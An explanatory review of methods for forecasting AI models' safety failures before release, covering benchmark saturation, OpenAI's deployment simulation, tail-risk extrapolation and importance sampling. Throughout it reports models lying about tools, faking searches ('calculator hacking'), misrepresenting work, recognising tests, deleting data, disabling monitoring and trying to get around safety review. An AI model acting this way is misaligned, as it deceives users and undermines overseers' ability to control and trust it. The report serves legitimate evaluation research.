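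The same models can score differently on a new set of prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 safety test and ran both versions on 14 models with the same automatic judge. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. The average score on English prompts was 0.06 lower with the new set. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

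Two models scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets, but on the new set a separate filter blocked every prompt before it reached them. Among the other 12 models, Kimi K2 dropped from second place to seventh. This could mean that developers had trained their models to refuse the old prompts, but the new set may just be harder. It covers more kinds of risk, and half of its prompts in this comparison use an additional attack technique.

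*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, notes that developers fix the failures that old prompts once caused, and that the prompts may leak into training data. Both can make a model look safe without making it safe against new attacks. *SSP-Bench* (2026) notes that a prompt every model refuses provides little information about which model is safer. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that its recent models were nearly perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. It planned to stop publishing those results and replace them with results from a harder set.

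OpenAI built the harder set around cases its existing models handled badly. The share of acceptable responses to harassment prompts rose from 70.6% for GPT-5.1 to 82.2% for GPT-5.5, with a slight dip in between. OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", and it separately estimates a harassment rate of about 0.056% of turns in representative conversations.

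### Known failures and new ones

A single confirmed failure on a stored prompt shows that a model can fail in that way, at least with the settings used in the test, regardless of how the team found the prompt. This makes red-team sets good regression tests, which check whether a fault that developers had fixed has come back. These tests need several replies per prompt, because a single reply has a 50% chance of missing a failure that occurs half the time. With five independent replies, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$.

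When the score on stored prompts falls, someone has to read the failures to find out why. On OpenAI's harder set, the score for hateful content fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, so the drop did not reveal a new safety problem.

A good result on known failures is weaker evidence about failures nobody has found. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from human red-teaming. This is a reason to expect fewer failures on similar requests, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also revised the card to identify which alignment tests it built after training, which helps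 readers judge whether training could have targeted a test directly.

In the worked example, nearly all of the new model's extra failures are on the 9,940 prompts that the team discarded because the old model had passed them. Running the new model once on those prompts would produce about 99 failures, while running it on the 60 stored prompts would usually produce none.

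## Does replaying real conversations predict how often a new model will fail?

A developer can avoid that selection by picking ordinary conversations at random, whether or not the old model failed in them, and having the new model answer them before release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's forecasts with the failure rates of GPT-5-series models in ChatGPT. The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

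### A new reply to an old conversation

The method has five steps:

1. From recent conversations with the old model, the software picks user messages uniformly at random and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each tracked category, another language model with a fixed prompt grades the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
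5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model.

$r(X \to Y)$ is the failure rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ is the rate when people use $X$ itself. The forecast for GPT-5.4's rate, $r(5.4)$, was $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$. This method is resampling, so GPT-5.2's earlier replies stay in the prefix.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are the Thinking versions, which reason before they answer. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The main study leaves out business accounts, coding agents, software that calls the models directly and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates describe only part of the models' use.

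Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include lying about tools, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. GPT-5 Thinking judged only the last reply in each conversation, and for those nine categories it also read the model's private reasoning.

### Forecasting the direction of a change

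The first comparison was with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's harder set of disallowed requests, which suffers from the selection effect. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, so three releases give 27 changes to predict:

| Changes compared | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Production rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
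| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Across all the tracked categories, including those without Challenging Prompts, simulation was right about 84% of the changes of at least 1.5 times.

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were ties. Every model had passed every prompt about extremism, so the scores predicted no direction, and Williams and colleagues counted this as wrong. Without the ties, simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7 of 10, a smaller gap than 92% against 54%. The ties are still a real weakness of a test that has become too easy.

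Simulation predicts the direction of a change by comparing two simulated rates, so an error that lowers both by the same proportion doesn't affect the prediction. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from about 14 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 25 for GPT-5.4, while the production rate rose from about 18 to 39. In 10 of the 12 large changes whose direction was predicted correctly, the simulated change was smaller than the real one. Some of this shortfall must come from selecting changes by their production rates, because chance exaggerates some of those that pass the threshold of 1.5. A developer also can't apply that threshold before release, because the new model's production rate isn't known yet.

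### Forecasting the rate itself

Williams and colleagues measured the error in each predicted rate by dividing the larger of the forecast and the outcome by the smaller. The error is 1.5 if the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 15, or the reverse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Over 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

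That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are common in every model and others are rare in every model. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's production rates. The median error is about 1.5 either way. The two methods differ in which categories they get wrong (rates are per 100,000 replies):

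| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it also tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method.

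Their main statistical test scored each forecast with a log loss. If a share $q$ of the real replies fail and the forecast was $p$, the loss is

$$-\,q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The simulation had a lower loss than predicting unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. To get a $p$-value, Williams and colleagues took the 20 differences in loss and reversed their signs in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average difference was at least as favourable to the simulation as the one actually observed ($p = 0.66$), so the test does not support the claim that simulation is better.

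A few common failures dominate this average. It would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts were excluded, and the simulation would have lost by much more if lying about tools were excluded. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the old rate a good prediction, and that the simulation has a bias that matters most in those categories. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

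### How blind was the GPT-5.4 forecast?

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI's blog post describes those for GPT-5.4 as pre-registered, but according to the paper, the team registered forecasts twice. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, kept the same categories and statistical tests, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

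After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues report the outcome at each stage:

| Forecasts | Better than unchanged rates | $p$ | Better than Challenging Prompts | $p$ |
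|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing the results | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

At every stage, the simulation failed to beat the assumption that rates would stay the same, so that finding doesn't depend on the corrections. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts is less certain, and Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

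Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline in this test, because its scores aren't rates. The team converted them to rates by fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales for each category, using results from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line for that category predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

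### Separating the prefixes from the software

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong for two reasons. The prefixes came from GPT-5.2's conversations, and the software that replayed them differed from the software behind ChatGPT. To separate the two, the team had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations after release:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

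The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same software on two sets of prefixes, so it isolates the effect of using borrowed prefixes. The second compares replayed replies with real ones from the same deployment, so it isolates the effect of the replay environment, meaning the software and any tools the model can use. For example, if the three rates were 30, 20 and 40, the borrowed prefixes would raise the forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the environment would halve it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast would be only 25% too low.

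Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was generating the replies through a different pipeline from the one ChatGPT uses, and have since corrected this.

Here the off-policy prefixes caused less error than the imperfect software. The figure of 2.5 includes the effects of both who wrote the earlier replies and when the conversations took place. GPT-5.2's conversations came from December and January and GPT-5.4's from March, when users may have been asking for different things. The figure could also be too low for some failures. If the replayed browser made calculator hacking unlikely in any conversation, changing the prefixes would have made little difference. GPT-5.2 and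 GPT-5.4 are also closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well for a model that can do something quite new.

Prefixes also go out of date. Across the categories, a model's rate often changed more from week to week than it did from that model to the next. The team had used old conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would have worked better. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which makes the comparison less clear.

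### Failures that take several replies

Deployment simulation replaces one reply in a real conversation with one from the new model. Suppose the new model tends to make a small error in its second reply that leads to a serious one in its fifth. When the simulation replays the fifth reply, the conversation history doesn't contain that small error.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They give no details, but the comparison of prefixes offers some support. The prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations contained its earlier mistakes and users' reactions to them. If those had greatly changed how often its next reply failed, its failure rates on the two sets of prefixes should have been far apart, unless a difference in users' requests cancelled the effect.

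This reasoning applies only to failures that a grader can recognise in the last reply. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models look through ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and several of the failures they found don't fit that description:

- An assistant ended almost every message with the same offer of further help, eight times in a row, until the user asked it to stop. Each offer was harmless by itself.
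- An assistant kept promising work "in the background" that it couldn't do. The user waited for hours before it admitted this.
- A user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms. The assistant's version deleted whole rows, which became clear only after the user ran it and lost the data.

A new model with the first habit would add one offer to a conversation in which the old model had made none, and the grader would probably not flag it. In the third case, the evidence is the user's next message, which a replay never produces. The production measurements are also based on one reply at a time, so a forecast could match them perfectly while both missed these failures.

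OpenAI separately tests how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It has a simulated user hold a long conversation with the model and checks every reply. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the results don't predict how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

### Failures that the old model didn't have

Stored conversations can reveal a new model's failures even if the old model never failed in that way. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When OpenAI had GPT-5.1 write new replies in earlier conversations and ran the automated audit on those replies, the audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. An ordinary question that involves arithmetic gives the model an opportunity for calculator hacking, whichever model wrote the earlier replies.

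This was a retrospective test on a failure that the team already knew about and that was common in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence that the audit is sensitive. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new failures. They calculate that it should have caught any new failure with a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases in the sample. This calculation assumes that the audit always detects a failure that occurs ten or more times, and detecting one common failure isn't enough to establish that. Other methods are needed to find failures too rare to show up in a sample of this size.

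### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so the test would understate its failure rate. Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise, since real people wrote the user's side. The team checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. Williams and colleagues give these rates:

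| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy classified the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests included programming tasks, competition mathematics and situations designed to tempt a model into cheating or scheming. The copy mostly recognised them by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. These formats are easy to recognise, and recognising them needn't change the model's answer. The reasoning measures are more informative about behaviour. In the alignment tests, the monitors judged more often than in simulated deployment that thoughts about testing had affected what the model did.

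The simulated conversations in this comparison used GPT-5.2's own prefixes, whereas a forecast for a new model uses an older model's replies. The new model might detect that those replies are not its own, and the table doesn't test for that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a forecast that did use prefixes from the previous model, GPT-5.5, and metagaming was again very rare in simulated deployment.

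### Agents need a simulated world

The replay environment is hardest to get right for agents. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send network requests. By the time a developer replays the task, the files have changed and the servers may return different responses. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would be dangerous, since it could delete data or leak secrets, which are failures the test is meant to detect before release.

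Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 replacing GPT-5.4 as the agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical response, including any temporary fault
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run commands
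- a searchable collection of tool responses from other tasks
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

Another model was then shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds. Random guessing would give 50%.

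The team had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this same judge, which they were also improving, so another judge might be better at telling the transcripts apart. Even if no judge could, the simulated and real transcripts could still have different failure rates. OpenAI's blog post reports that misalignment rates for replayed GPT-5.4 tasks were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. Those tasks came from internal use where OpenAI had a complete copy of the code, and the original run becomes less helpful as the new agent departs further from it.

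### Replaying old public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so the team repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models had the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected by chance but not very reliable.

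These results are surprisingly good, given that the prefixes are two to three years old and contain replies by much weaker models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat prefixes even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in ChatGPT. But it also notes that about two thirds of the conversations used had at most two user messages, so the older replies had little chance to influence the new ones. A good forecast from WildChat is therefore little evidence about long conversations.

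Sheahan and Carroll's companion post reports larger errors than the paper because it adds two models, o3 and GPT-5. For the misalignment categories, the average error is a factor of 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as an outside researcher would have to, raised the average error to 4.0 in the post and 3.1 in the paper.

WildChat's predictions were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The 3.6 average already includes all six categories, so the 37 must be a different kind of average, and a few very large errors may account for much of it. WildChat does poorly here because it contains almost no conversations in which a model uses tools over many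 steps.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented conversations. However, an OpenAI model judged the replies, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. OpenAI has no access to the other companies' logs, so it couldn't check their models' scores against failure rates in use.

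### The same grader before and after release

The main study has a similar limitation, because OpenAI built the models, chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions and measured the outcomes. Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's errors. If the grader detects only half of the lies about tools, the forecast and the production rate could agree exactly while both are half the true rate. Williams and colleagues had validated their graders in earlier work, but they warn that detecting deception depends on the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning, which future models may not do.

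An outside team could replay WildChat with its own grader, but only someone with access to the private logs can check whether a forecast came true. All the comparisons with production rates described here come from OpenAI.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts for new models. For its GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations and called the method "still experimental". Two months later, it said it couldn't fairly check those forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much that the new production rates weren't comparable.

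The GPT-5.6 card, which contains that admission, also forecast how the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, would differ from GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, harmful mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and misrepresented work would become about 30% less common. The replays contained no calculator hacking. OpenAI selected these changes using a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change would pass the threshold by chance.

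The card also reports how well the improved software reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the environment, because GPT-5.5 was answering prefixes from its own conversations. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were not.

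For coding agents inside OpenAI, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model. Some of the prefixes came from staff using an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction relied partly on data from the new model. The simulated runs were also easier to distinguish from real ones than before, and the judge labeled them as real 42% of the time.

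GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's account of the model's system card, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol and never tried to get around an automatic safety review, while Sol tried to in 5% of cases.

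## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be forecast?

In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the automatic safety review. A result like this puts an upper limit on how common the failure can be, which depends on the number of samples, but it doesn't rule the failure out.

### What a clean test proves

If a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of replies, the chance that $n$ independent replies contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

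$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 100,000 replies produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.003%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. At that rate, a service that writes a billion replies a day could still have about 30,000 failures a day.

Now suppose that a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and the test contains one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is

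$$1-\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

If a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, about nine in ten tests of a million conversations would miss it, which is why Williams and colleagues name failures this rare as a limit of deployment simulation. A test would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure.

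The bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble real traffic and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound for 100,000 replies doubles to 0.006%. Unknown failures are harder to detect. If a perfect grader found no cases of a known failure in 700,000 replies, the bound would be 0.0004%. For new failures in a sample of that size, Williams and colleagues' threshold is 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher, because it requires ten cases instead of one and allows for up to ten new kinds of failure at once.

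### The probability behind each reply

A single reply either shows a failure or doesn't, but the query that prompted it has some probability of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability, $p(x)$. A developer can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query. Two queries that each got a safe reply might have elicitation probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001, a difference that can't be seen from those two replies.

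If $n$ queries get one reply each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

Often a few queries account for most of this risk. Suppose that ten out of a million queries have an elicitation probability of 0.1 and the rest have one of a billionth. The ten produce one failure on average, and the other 999,990 together produce 0.001. To forecast the risk at scale, a developer therefore needs to know how high the highest probabilities will be. (Jones and colleagues also found cases in which many small probabilities added up to a high risk although no single query was especially dangerous.)

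### Extending the tail

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The method estimates it for an $n$ larger than the test:

1. Estimate $p(x)$ for each of $m$ test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
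4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ and convert the score back to a probability.

With $a$ and $b$ for the slope and intercept of the line, and $\psi_n$ for the score that one query in $n$ reaches, the last step is

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $b$ in the solved formula, which doesn't follow from the line above it.)

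The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls in a nearly straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the Gumbel here, by analogy with how a model's loss falls during training, but they don't prove it.

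Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries. The first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts:

| Queries, $n$ | Probability that one query in $n$ reaches, $Q(n)$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

In the measured rows, the probability rises from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, so its exponent moves a third of the way to zero. If $\psi$ follows a straight line, the exponent moves another third of the remaining way with each further tenfold increase in queries, to −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19. No query in this test had more than a tiny chance of causing a failure, but the forecast is that a million queries will include one that fails about 6.5% of the time.

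### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested for misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, and the researchers measured how likely Claude models were to give harmful instructions. For misaligned actions, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

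They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one failure. The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average factors by which the forecasts were wrong, converted from the paper's logarithmic errors:

| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
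|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 20 | 300 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

The tail fit clearly beats the baseline, whose curve depends mostly on ordinary queries. It is also less likely to give false reassurance, since it underestimated the highest misuse probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. But an average error of a factor of 50 is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of more than 3,000, though mostly on very small probabilities.

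Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of a key word in it, because this can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. But a harmful reply can take many other forms. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the key word. Their forecasts of the key word's highest probability, for at most 10,000 queries, were wrong by an average factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that it would stay the same as in the test.

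### If users send different queries

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same generator produced both sets. The results therefore show how accurate the method is for a larger number of queries, but not for different kinds of queries. If real users write more persistent or inventive queries than the generator does, the line describes the wrong population and the forecast may be far too low. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model, and suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release.

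Even when test and deployment queries have identical distributions, the tail can contain failures that can't be predicted from the test results. In the example with ten dangerous queries in a million, a test of 1,000 queries would miss all ten 99% of the time. In those cases, all 1,000 elicitation probabilities would be a billionth, and no line fitted to them would extrapolate to 0.1.

### Sampling risky conversations more often

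If a developer already suspects where failures will occur, it can test more conversations of that kind and then correct for having done so. This is called stratified sampling. The overall failure rate is

$$R = \sum_g w_g\,r_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of real traffic and $r_g$ is its failure rate in the test. A set of stored red-team successes can't supply these weights, because nobody knows what share of traffic it represents.

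Suppose a risky group makes up 1% of traffic, and a developer takes half of its 100,000 test conversations from that group. If 20 of those 50,000 fail, the group's failure rate is 0.04%, and it contributes 0.01 × 0.04% = 0.0004% to the overall rate. A plain random sample of 100,000 would have included about 1,000 conversations from the group, and about two-thirds of such samples would have contained no failures from it.

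The other 50,000 conversations represent 99% of traffic. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for that traffic is 3/50,000 = 0.006%, about 15 times the risky group's whole contribution. So nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about conversations in which nobody expected a failure. Oversampling the risky group raised this bound, because a plain sample would have included twice as many of these other conversations. The estimate also depends on the risky group's assumed share of traffic. If that share is 2% instead of 1%, the group's contribution doubles.

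Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future versions of deployment simulation but haven't tried it. They add that it won't help if a new model has abilities that old conversations don't elicit.

### Sampling from a less safe model

The same correction works for replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and sample replies from this unsafe version. They then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

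$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(r_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(r_i \mid x)}\, f(x,r_i)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would have a 5% chance of producing even one harmful reply. The data here is off-policy, but since both models' probabilities are known, the estimate is correct on average. In a single run it may be too low if the unsafe version seldom writes some kind of harmful reply that the original does write.

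Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable reply, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 sampled replies to each request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74% of them. The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

The estimated probability of a harmful reply can also depend heavily on the user's wording. Another model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 0.19. The one-in-a-million figure is uncertain, because 10,000 plain samples can't confirm a probability that low. Still, a forecast based on one wording per request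 could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and reported close agreement. This test was easy because the held-out set was only a little more than twice as large as the first. Each request also had 25 versions, which were split at random, so the data used for the forecast included another version of almost every held-out query.

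### Reaching rare events in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a prompt produces an extremely long or repetitive reply, without using the model's weights or token probabilities. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produced the longest replies. They then vary those prompts to get a new set of 1,000 whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest reply from the 100, and repeat.

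For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the probabilities from each stage gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%. This estimate took 3,700 replies. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one reply that long.

The prompts were strings of 40 tokens chosen by a mathematical rule, so they don't resemble users' messages. The rule uses another model's vocabulary, and changing that model changed some estimates greatly. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a 20,000-token reply was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures don't estimate how common these replies are in deployment.

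Other researchers have studied much rarer events by choosing simpler ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of estimating how often a particular token will be a model's most probable next token over a specified distribution of inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) attempts this for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A single token is easy to recognise, but harmful behaviour can rarely be identified from one token.

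### Has anyone checked a forecast after release?

None of these five papers compares its estimates with failures in a live deployment. Jones and colleagues checked theirs against held-out generated queries, Angell and colleagues used held-out rewordings, and Eshra and colleagues compared four of their settings with plain sampling from the same artificial prompts. Williams and colleagues did check forecasts after release, but only for failures common enough to count. One of the rarest was extremist content from GPT-5.4, which they forecast at 1.3 per 100,000 replies and which actually occurred at a rate of 4.6. At the forecast rate, 100,000 simulated replies contain about one failure, so chance could explain much of the error.

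Checking a forecast of one failure in 10 million would be far harder. A developer would have to grade about 100 million live replies to find ten real failures. If the grader wrongly flagged only one good reply in 10,000, those ten would be mixed in with 10,000 false alarms.

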